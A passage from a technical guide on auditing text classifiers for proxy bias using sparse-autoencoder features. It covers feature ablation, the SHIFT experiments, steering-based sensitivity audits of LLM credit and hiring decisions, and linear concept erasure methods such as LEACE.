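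A label can also fit the examples but fail when the same thing is written differently. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with features whose labels described a topic, such as "diseases and conditions". Each feature was active on an English sentence and on a Russian paraphrase of it. When Karne reworded the English sentence, 7% to 15% of the features stopped responding, depending on the layer. In Serbian, 21% to 30% did. In the deepest layer tested, the features failed to respond in 26% of cases in the Latin alphabet and 35% in Cyrillic, even though the words were the same.

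The same problem could easily affect dialects, which Karne did not test. Suppose an insult feature misses many insults in a dialect. Its average activation will be lower for comments in that dialect, and an auditor who trusts the label may wrongly conclude that they contain fewer insults, even though the feature's contribution to the score was measured correctly.

Labels based on examples also describe what activates a feature, which can differ from how the feature affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both in two Gemma 2 models. They scored each feature on how well the words that activate it match the words its direction corresponds to, and on how much more the model produces those words when the feature is strengthened. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly responded to particular words,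 while those in the last third mostly influenced the output.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a feature that was most active when a chatbot said things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so the obvious label was "AI self-disclaimer". When the researchers varied the feature's strength on questions like "Are you sentient?", the chatbot gave fewer disclaimers at both the highest and the lowest settings. If the feature produced disclaimers, strengthening it should not have made them rarer.

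An auditor should record what activates a feature separately from how the feature affects the score. The description "Active on dropped *g* and habitual *be*; raises the toxicity logit by 0.9 where active" is more useful than "toxic slang" because someone else can test both the activation pattern and the effect.

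## Removing features and measuring the change in score

An ablation checks the gradient's estimate by running the classifier without the feature.

Suppose a toxicity classifier computes its logit from two features:

$$s = -3 + 2.0\,z_{\text{insult}} + 1.2\,z_{\text{dialect}}$$

A harmless comment in dialect has an insult activation of 0.1 and a dialect activation of 1.5. Its logit is −3 + 0.2 + 1.8 = −1.0, which gives a probability of 0.27. If the site removes anything above 0.2, this comment comes down. Setting the dialect feature to zero lowers the logit to −2.8 and the probability to 0.06, so the comment stays up. Setting the insult feature to zero instead lowers the logit to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23, so the comment still comes down.

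The dialect feature adds 1.8 to the logit of any comment that activates it this strongly, but this does not always change the decision. A comment with an insult activation of 2.0 gets a probability of 0.94 with the dialect feature and 0.73 without it, and is taken down either way. An auditor should therefore report both the average change in the logit and the number of decisions that the ablation reverses.

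### Choosing the replacement value

In a real network, the auditor edits the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at the layer where the SAE sits and lets the later layers run as usual:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (z_j - r)\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $r$ is the value that replaces the activation $z_j$ of the feature with direction $\mathbf{v}_j$.

Usually, $r$ is set to 0. Shan and Mueller (2025) argue in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* that zero makes sense for an SAE feature even though it is arbitrary for a raw activation. Most SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so zero is an ordinary value that usually means the pattern is absent.

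An average value is a safer replacement for a feature that is active in nearly every text, because the later layers may never have received activations without it. The auditor has to decide which comments to average over. Suppose the dialect feature averages 1.2 in dialect comments and 0.1 in standard English ones. Replacing the harmless comment's activation of 1.5 with 1.2 lowers the comment's probability only to 0.204, so it is still removed. Replacing it with 0.1 lowers the probability to 0.06, and the comment stays up. The standard English average is the right one here, because the auditor wants to know how the comment would have scored if the feature had been no more active than in standard English.

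The formula leaves the SAE's error term in place. Some programs instead pass the SAE's reconstruction, without the feature, to the later layers, which removes the error term as well as the feature. If the reconstruction alone lowers the logit by 0.5, the auditor will measure a drop of 2.3 and attribute all of it to the dialect feature, which accounts for only 1.8. Marks and colleagues found that a small language model did much worse at a grammar task when they removed the SAE errors from the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer.

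### Removing features singly and together

An SAE often splits a concept across several features, which can then substitute for each other, like the women's college and the chess club on the résumé. Suppose one feature responds to dialect grammar and another to dialect vocabulary, and a later layer raises the toxicity logit by 1.8 if either is active. In a comment that activates both, removing only one doesn't change the logit.

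If the later layer instead needs both features, removing either one lowers the logit by 1.8, so adding the two results gives twice the real penalty.

It is worth ablating each high-ranked feature alone and then all the features for the same concept together. The joint ablation gives the size of the penalty, and the single ablations help show which features are responsible.

### Checking that the effect is specific

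Removing almost anything from a network can change its score, so the auditor needs a comparison. One option is to remove 100 random features, one at a time, and score the same comments. If removing the dialect feature lowers the logit by 1.8 and removing a random feature rarely changes it by more than 0.1, the drop is unlikely to be a general effect of removing features.

The random features should be active on about as many tokens as the dialect feature, and about as strongly. Removing an inactive feature doesn't change the score, so almost any active feature would look important compared with a random set that is mostly inactive.

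The auditor can also check what else the ablation changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does this in a toy model whose true features are known. It divides the drop in the target feature's output by the average change in all the other features' outputs, and a ratio near 1 means the ablation did general damage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, apply a similar idea to text. They train a simple classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, then remove the features for one class and check that only that class's classifier gets worse.

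For a moderation system, the most important check is whether it still catches abuse after the ablation. If ablating the dialect feature closes the gap but the classifier then misses a third of the real insults, the feature carried information needed to detect abuse. The auditor should measure the share of abuse missed separately for each dialect, on comments that were not used to choose the features.

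Finally, the finding may depend on the particular SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether an ablation in one SAE has a counterpart in another. The experiment used models that process images, with five SAEs in each of three settings. Li matched features by how similar their directions were, ablated each member of a pair separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

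$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

$\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change from ablating the first feature, $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ is the change from ablating its match, and the sums run over a set of images. Li counted an ablation as reproduced if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the same direction but half the size only just passes.

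Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of the pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes were not chance. But in the worst setting, seven ablations in eight had no single counterpart in the other SAE. Two features can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image, so similar directions are not enough to make them counterparts.

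Text classifiers may behave differently, but an auditor with access to a second SAE should still repeat the joint ablation with it. The two SAEs' individual features need not match. If ablating the second SAE's dialect features also removes most of the gap, the penalty is unlikely to be an artefact of the first SAE.

### SHIFT: nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues used ablation to repair a classifier they had deliberately biased. They call the method Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

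The training set contained biographies of nurses and professors from Bias in Bios, selected so that every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The labels therefore matched both job and gender, and a classifier could do equally well in training by learning either one. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

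The researchers then estimated how SAE features throughout the model affected the classifier's predictions, and kept the 67 with substantial effects. For each feature, they read passages that activated it and checked which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the job, including some that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased biographies, using activations from the ablated model.

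The table gives the results on the test set, in percent. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
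| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features chosen using test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 individual activations chosen using test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equal in size, the gender accuracy $G$ also gives the gap between people who fit the stereotype and people who do not:

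$$\text{gap} = 2G - 100$$

The original classifier was right about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the female professors and male nurses. Ablation reduced this 75-point gap to 8 points, and retraining reduced it to 4.

The concept bottleneck classifies a text by how closely the model's representation of it matches each of a list of concepts. It helped less than SHIFT. For the two rows chosen using test labels, the researchers automatically removed whatever contributed most to gender accuracy on balanced data. With SAE features, this did no better than human judgement, and worse for the worst-off group. With individual activations, it did much worse, because the activations that carried information about gender also helped to identify the job.

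Choosing which features to remove with SHIFT doesn't require balanced labels, which helps auditors who have only biased data. But the researchers who tested it already knew that gender was the problem, and the two jobs in their test, nurse and professor, are easy to tell apart. In an audit of a recruiter's classifier, people may disagree about whether a feature for "team sports" is relevant.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model, where the ablation did more harm. Removing 43 of 46 features cut gender accuracy from 81.9% to 51.5%, so the gap almost disappeared, but profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from nearly 100% to about 78%, so part of the gap closed because the classifier got worse at recognising the people it had favoured. Retraining raised profession accuracy to 95.0%, and almost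 none of the bias returned. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, although these were not matched for activity.

### Replacing the human judge

Reading features takes time, so Karvonen and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how closely each feature related to gender and to profession. They gave it five passages that activated the feature and five words that the feature promoted. Its agreement with human ratings was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model often missed a feature's relation to a concept.

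They score the outcome by how much of the lost accuracy the ablation recovers:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the balanced test set, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ belongs to a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. For the Pythia classifier, ablation alone gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

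A faster version skips the language model's judgements and removes the features that contribute most to a classifier trained to predict gender. Across SAEs, the scores with and without the judgements were closely correlated. The faster version requires gender labels, which an auditor may not have. It also risks removing features that are useful for the job, because nobody reads them first.

*SAEBench* (2025) made the score part of a standard set of tests for SAEs, with 10 or 20 features removed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows why it is unwise for an auditor to choose between SAEs by this score. For two of four SAEs, the score with ten features removed fell as training went on, as though training made them worse. The score is also noisy. One SAE averaged 0.174 over five repeats, and Chanin estimates that two single runs have to differ by 0.031 before the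 difference means much. In artificial data with known features, the score was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many features were removed.

### Is the task too easy?

The most serious objection to the SHIFT experiment is that it does not need an SAE. Most English biographies repeatedly use *he*, *she*, *his* and *her*. Features that respond to these words are easy to find and remove, but it is just as easy to remove the words from the text directly.

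Critics split the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from the Pythia classifier into two groups and tested removing each group alone. Ten of the features belonged to the sparse autoencoder at the start of the network, where the activations represent individual words before the network has added any context. Removing only those 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as good as removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

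The critics then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts instead of removing features. A linear classifier on an early layer reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group. This matches SHIFT with retraining and doesn't require anyone to inspect features. The same deletion gave only 86.5% on the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used. With a different model, the critics trained a classifier on the average of the word embeddings in each biography, without using the network's layers, and it reached 92.7%.

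De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns left large gaps, which seems to contradict this, but their classifiers distinguished 28 occupations, some of them similar, such as surgeon and physician. Nurses and professors have such different working vocabularies that, once the pronouns are gone, a classifier can probably learn the job much more easily than any remaining trace of gender.

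The objection shows that we cannot use this task to tell whether SHIFT is better than a deletion list, not that SHIFT fails. Karvonen and colleagues also tried Amazon reviews, where the classifier should learn the rating and ignore the type of product. This task may have the same weakness, because single words like "battery" or "novel" often reveal the type of product.

A harder test would use a penalty that no short list of words captures. For example, researchers could train a toxicity classifier on data in which every toxic comment is in a dialect and every harmless one is in standard English, then test it on insults and harmless comments in both varieties. One team would use SHIFT to choose SAE features to remove, a second would spend the same time listing words to delete, and a third would remove a single direction for dialect. The result would answer the objection if SHIFT's classifier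 treated the two varieties more equally than the others did and still caught the insults.

### Specialised dictionaries

An auditor can't ablate a feature that the SAE never learned, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) try to fix this by training an existing SAE further on text related to the task. Starting from five biographies, they retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from a large public collection, trained the Pythia SAEs further on it, and repeated the nurse and professor experiment.

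Without retraining the classifier, worst-group accuracy was 76.0% with the ordinary SAEs and 88.5% with the specialised ones. With retraining, the two results were nearly equal, at 89.0% and 89.5% respectively.

The first comparison may overstate the advantage of the specialised SAEs. Muhamed and colleagues chose the features using balanced labels and tried removing from 1 to 200 of them. Their figures for the ordinary SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by choosing features with human judgement. If Muhamed and colleagues reused those figures, some of the 12.5-point gain may come from how they chose the features.

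In another experiment, more relevant to rare proxies, they cut the ordinary SAEs to an eighth of their size, so that many features were missing. Worst-group accuracy after ablation was 48.6%, and retraining the classifier raised it only to 57.1%. After further training on the retrieved text, the same small SAEs reached 78.8%, or 88.5% with the classifier retrained. For a dialect or religious community that is rare in general text, a small SAE trained on relevant comments may therefore be more useful to an auditor than a large general one.

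### A faster search for features

SHIFT also takes a lot of computing, because it estimates each feature's effect with repeated passes through the model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace this search with a regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features at one layer and finds weights that predict the label from them:

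$$\min_{\mathbf{a}}\; L_{\text{pred}}(y, \mathbf{a}^\top \mathbf{z}) + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ holds the feature activations, $y$ is the label, and $a_j$ is the weight of feature $j$. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero.

The table compares the two methods on the nurse and professor task. The times exclude the human reading, and the accuracies are for the worst group after retraining the classifier.

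| Model | Features, SHIFT | Features, CircuitLasso | Seconds, SHIFT | Seconds, CircuitLasso | Worst group, SHIFT | Worst group, CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49 | 41 | 356 | 62 | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65 | 55 | 477 | 73 | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 59 | 1,056 | 125 | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The accuracies are effectively equal, and the new method is six to eight times faster. An auditor may care more about the shorter list of features, since reading them probably takes longer than computing them.

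The regression finds features that predict the label, but Guo and colleagues proved that this cannot establish that the classifier uses them. The ablation afterwards has to establish that. The search could also miss a feature that influences the classifier, if the regression gives it no weight because another feature predicts the label equally well.

Simpler methods did about as well on this task. A classifier restricted to a few SAE features reached 91.0% for the worst group on Gemma 2 9B, and the concept bottleneck reached 91.5%. CircuitLasso without retraining reached 69.8%. These results come from the same two professions, so the objection that the task is too easy still applies.

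### Removing a stereotype without removing recognition

A model sometimes needs to recognise group membership. A translation program, for example, may have to identify a name as a woman's to choose the right pronoun. Shan and Mueller tested whether ablation can weaken a stereotype without damaging this ability.

They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label beside each. There were five tasks: matching names to race, names to gender, professions to race, professions to gender, and professions to level of education. The names have correct answers in the dataset, so the researchers measured accuracy. For the professions, they measured how far the model's answers were from a reference distribution:

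$$\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, R) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of answers in category $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share in the reference. For race and gender, the reference gives every group an equal share. For education, it comes from US labour statistics.

They ranked features mainly by attribution, using integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the probability of the model's answer, or by how closely each feature's activation correlated with the demographic label. For each ranking, they took the top 100 features in every layer and set their activations to zero at the end of each name or profession.

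Removing the features with the highest attribution for matching names to race reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. Removing the corresponding gender features reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1%, and accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. Removing the features most correlated with race in the profession task worked less well, lowering accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reducing racial stereotyping.

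If the model assigns a profession to women 90% of the time, the divergence from equal shares is 0.37. Reducing that by 6.1% corresponds to assigning the profession to women about 89% of the time, so the effect on gender is slight.

The researchers had chosen these features for their effect on labelling names, so it is odd that removing them did not eliminate the model's accuracy on names. Other features may carry the same information, as in the example with dialect grammar and vocabulary. The researchers found that the removed features activated mostly on formal and technical language rather than on words for race or gender. They suggest that the model associates such language with competence and with particular groups.

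Damage to the model can also look like a reduction in bias on this measure, because a model that assigned race or gender at random would come very close to equal shares. Checking accuracy on names gives some protection against this, but it does not show that the model still handles professions sensibly.

The education task can reveal such damage because its reference comes from real data. Removing the features with the highest attribution increased the divergence by 75.5%. The model began to answer "Bachelor's" for nearly every profession, including counsellors, for whom it had mostly answered "Master's". Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse. Without the features that distinguish one profession from another, the model gives the answer that was most common in training. Removing the features chosen by correlation, however, reduced the divergence by 30.7%.

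Features chosen by gradient may have larger effects, as Guo and colleagues found, but the education result shows that a larger effect is not always an improvement. An auditor who wants to repair a classifier should try both lists and compare how they change its errors.

Averages can also hide harm to particular professions. Removing the race features lowered the divergence by 1.27 for engineers and 1.45 for sheriffs, but raised it by 0.36 for janitors. A company that checked only the average might remove one stereotype and introduce another without noticing.

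### Training a classifier that avoids the features

A company that finds a penalty can also train a new classifier instead of ablating the old one each time it runs. However, removing the unwanted features before training is not always enough. Suppose the company removes a feature for women's clubs and retrains on its past hiring decisions. If women who join such clubs also tend to mention softball, the new classifier can learn to penalize mentions of softball instead.

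Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, add a penalty to discourage this. They first subtract the set $U$ of unwanted features from the activations:

$$\mathbf{h}_+ = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{j \in U} z_j \mathbf{v}_j$$

Then they train a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ on what remains:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(y, \mathbf{h}_+) + \beta \sum_{j \in U} |\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{v}_j|$$

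$L_{\text{CE}}$ measures the classification errors, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{v}_j$ is the weight that feature $j$ would have in the logit, so the second term penalizes reliance on each unwanted direction, even if some of that direction is still present.

They tested this with Mistral-7B, a language model, on three tasks. One task was to detect toxic requests among 2,853 real messages to chatbots, after training on a different collection of conversations. A language model labeled some features as irrelevant to safety, such as one that responded to the word "According". The table gives F1 scores in percent.

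| Task | Ordinary training | Features removed | Features removed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 41.0 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Which reply people prefer | 69.0 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Diagnosis from a conversation | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

Without the penalty, removing the features made almost no difference on toxic requests. The result for diagnosis is less certain because it varied a lot between training runs. In SHIFT, by contrast, retraining on the biased data after removing the features brought back very little of the bias, perhaps because the words for the two jobs were easy to learn.

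Wu and colleagues removed every feature that seemed irrelevant to the task and measured accuracy on new data, not score gaps between groups. Their results therefore give reason to try the method on a classifier that penalizes a proxy, but do not show that it works there. The method's own penalty can also miss some substitutes because it affects features whose directions are similar to an unwanted one. Softball and women's clubs, for example, could appear on the same résumés and still have unrelated directions.

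The replacement needs fresh matched pairs, including some with softball, and the results can't show whether the old classifier penalised applicants for women's clubs.

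## Testing a named attribute by moving its direction

An auditor who already suspects a particular attribute, such as sex or race, can estimate a single direction in the classifier's activations along which that attribute varies, shift each text's activations along it, and measure the change in score. This avoids searching through thousands of features.

### Estimating a direction and moving along it

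The simplest estimate is the difference in means. The auditor collects texts that signal one group and texts that signal the other, runs both sets through the classifier, averages the activations at one layer, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_b - \boldsymbol{\mu}_a, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_b$ is the average for the group under study, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_a$ is the average for the reference group, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. $\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h}$ is a text's position along the direction. Apart from the attribute, the two sets of texts should differ as little as possible. If most of the texts about women describe nurses, the direction will point partly towards nursing.

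Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the activations:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\mathbf{v}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the text moves by the average difference between the groups. Projection removal instead sets the text's position along the direction to zero:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

Affine concept editing moves every text to the midpoint $m$ between the two groups:

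$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h} - m)\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbf{u}^\top\boldsymbol{\mu}_a + \mathbf{u}^\top\boldsymbol{\mu}_b\bigr)$$

Suppose men's résumés have an average position of 10 along a gender direction and women's an average of 14, and the interview logit falls by 0.1 for each unit. A woman's résumé at 15 then scores 0.4 lower than a man's equally good résumé at 11. Affine editing moves both to 12, which closes the gap by raising her logit by 0.3 and lowering his by 0.1. Projection removal moves both to 0, which also closes the gap but raises her logit by 1.5 and his by 1.1, so both become much more likely to get an interview. It also gives the later layers a value far from any they normally receive.

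### A six-step sensitivity audit

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) developed an audit that uses steering in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. The steps below follow their example of a bank that asks a language model to judge loan applicants.

1. Establish how the bank uses the model. It receives an applicant's profile and answers "Good" or "Bad" for the credit risk.
2. State the requirement. Here, the answer should not depend on the applicant's gender.
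3. Write the test inputs, in this case by turning rows of a table into sentences.
4. Estimate a gender direction from a separate set of texts.
5. Take explicit mentions of gender out of the profiles, move each profile along the direction by different amounts, and record the answers.
6. Calculate the average sensitivity and compare it with a threshold for what counts as negligible.

For the fourth step, they used sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes. They weighted each sentence's activations by how strongly the model's output associated the sentence with one gender, and measured activations relative to the average for neutral sentences, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_0$. They then scaled the direction so that values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 roughly cover the range of gender signals the model shows on such texts.

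The fifth step first moves each profile to the neutral point and then pushes it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \rho\,\mathbf{u} + \lambda\mathbf{v}, \qquad \rho = \mathbf{u}^\top(\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_0)$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is now the scaled direction. They used eleven values of $\lambda$ and fitted a straight line to the outputs. The slope of the line is the sensitivity score. If the probability of "Bad" falls steadily from 0.44 at the male end to 0.34 at the female end, the slope is −0.05, or −5 percentage points per unit of $\lambda$.

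They applied the audit to four simulated tasks:

| Task | Input | Output | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | A defendant's words, in African American or standard English | Conviction rate, death penalty rate | Race |
| Credit | 1,000 loan applicants' profiles | Probability of "Bad" | Gender |
| University admission | Grades, activities, recommendation letters, first name | Probability of "Yes" | Gender, race |
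| Medical diagnosis | An exam question about a patient | Probability of the correct answer | Gender, race |

For comparison, they ran an ordinary input test on the same models, changing the stated gender or race, the first name, or the dialect. Both methods mostly found little bias in admissions and medicine, but the methods sometimes disagreed sharply in credit and trials. The table gives four examples in percentage points. For credit, a negative number means fewer "Bad" ratings for women. For trials, a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants.

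| Model and outcome | Input test | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, bad credit | −0.69 | −5.11 |
| Fin-Llama3 (a finance model), bad credit | +1.10 | −3.66 |
| Ministral, conviction | −0.29 | +6.61 |
| Saul (a legal model), conviction | +2.91 | +19.66 |

The two columns use different scales. The input test compares two groups, while the sensitivity score measures the effect of moving one unit along a direction whose length depends on the texts used to build it. A score seven times the input gap therefore doesn't mean that the input test missed six sevenths of the penalty.

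### Does an artificial push show what happens to real applicants?

A classifier might respond to a shift along an attribute's direction that no real input would produce. Cyberey and colleagues asked whether their scores reflect actual risks of bias and concluded that they do.

For their main evidence, they added first names to the credit profiles without stating the applicant's gender, and used US birth records to find what share of people with each name were female. With names given almost entirely to one sex, Llama 3.1 rated women as bad risks 4.26 points less often than men, which is close to its sensitivity score. For Fin-Llama3, stating the gender had suggested a bias against women, but with names the model rated women as bad risks 1.84 points less often than men, the same direction as in the steering test. Steering had therefore revealed a bias that also appeared with ordinary inputs,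 but not when the gender was stated.

The size of the effect is less certain. Llama 3.1's gap shrank to 0.54 points when the test included all names except those between 40% and 60% female, so a sensitivity score is closer to a worst case than to the average effect on applicants.

The evidence on race is weaker. In the trial task, steering towards the Black end of the race direction raised conviction rates in all four models. But three of the models convicted speakers of African American English slightly less often than speakers of standard English. Stating that the defendant was Black lowered the conviction rate in all four, by 14.70 points for Saul. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often associated a sentence with a group other than the one it was labelled with. If so, the score may reflect a penalty on whatever the models associate with Black speakers, but it does not show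 that they convicted actual speakers of the dialect more often.

The result can also depend on the texts used to build the direction. With a race direction from a second dataset, Saul's score for convictions fell from 19.66 to 4.62, perhaps because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. The other models' scores changed much less.

Another concern is that pushing along a gender direction might disturb other information, such as credit history. To check this, they calculated how much of the variation in the model's output each input field explains by itself:

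$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

This is the first-order Sobol' index, where $x_i$ is an input field and $y$ is the output. In the credit task, steering changed the index of each of the five most important fields by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. Steering sometimes had a larger effect in admissions. It lowered Ministral's index for grades from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59, though stating gender and race in the prompt caused a change of similar size, raising the index to 0.69.

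A better way to show that an attribute affects real applicants is to start with an actual gap and neutralise the direction. If the gap closes, the direction carried at least part of the signal that caused it.

### Neutralising race and gender in hiring models

Karvonen and Marks did this with language models that decided whether to interview IT applicants. They used 111 real résumés, changed the names to signal race and sex, and told the models not to discriminate. Under these conditions, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than about two percentage points.

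The gaps grew when the prompts were more realistic. Adding a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page raised the gap for Mistral Small from 2 points to 11. With Meta's text, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points, even when averaged over four instructions against bias.

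Every gap the realistic prompts produced favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages in Meta's text that praise varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged this pattern, left gaps of similar size. A prompt combining the culture of Palantir, a data analytics company, with a job in Texas gave the same pattern.

The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet received the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, with matching pronouns. It recommended interviewing Williams because her government IT experience was transferable, but rejected Baker partly because his experience was mostly in government. Someone who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

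Karvonen and Marks then applied affine concept editing to the four open models. They estimated the race and gender directions from short artificial scenarios, and divided each difference in means by the spread of the activations:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_b - \boldsymbol{\mu}_a}{\boldsymbol{\sigma} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ holds the standard deviation of each activation, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The division keeps a few activations with a wide range from dominating the direction. The researchers scaled the direction to length 1, then moved every token to the midpoint between the groups in every layer. They had also tried projection removal, which worked on two of the models but left the two Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

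The editing usually reduced the gaps to less than one point, and always to less than 2.5. It also removed most of the advantage the models had given alumni of historically Black colleges, although the race direction may also have captured some of the colleges' prestige.

They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure the loss in general performance. The table also gives the share of candidates each model selected for interview under the realistic prompt. All figures are percentages.

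| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The edit probably made Gemma 3 12B more lenient towards all applicants, although Karvonen and Marks think the changes in interview rates mainly reflect the correction of bias. The model's interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising a disfavoured half of the applicants to the level of the rest adds only half the gap to the average, so correcting bias would explain the whole rise only if the gap had been 27 points. An employer who used the edited model would have to check the quality of the longer shortlist as well as its balance.

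An auditor who repeats the experiment should also neutralise random directions for comparison, as with random features. The study is also limited because it compared only Black with White and male with female candidates, and its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that recruiters use.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Researchers were removing attributes from activations before they began steering chatbots. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trace this history in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. A later method trains an eraser against a linear classifier that is trained to recover the attribute.

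*LEACE* (2023) replaced this repeated training with a formula. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activations. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - W^{+} P\, W(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

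The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the difference between the groups, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the overall average. In a test with 18 part-of-speech categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still partly recover the categories.

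The researchers then tested LEACE on BERT's activations for the biographies in Bias in Bios. Across occupations, the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158 and accuracy rose to 78.1%.

The gap could return because LEACE equalises men and women over all biographies, while the true positive rate compares them within each occupation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the attribute is associated with the correct answer, erasing the attribute overall must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave a linear trace of the attribute among people with the same correct answer.

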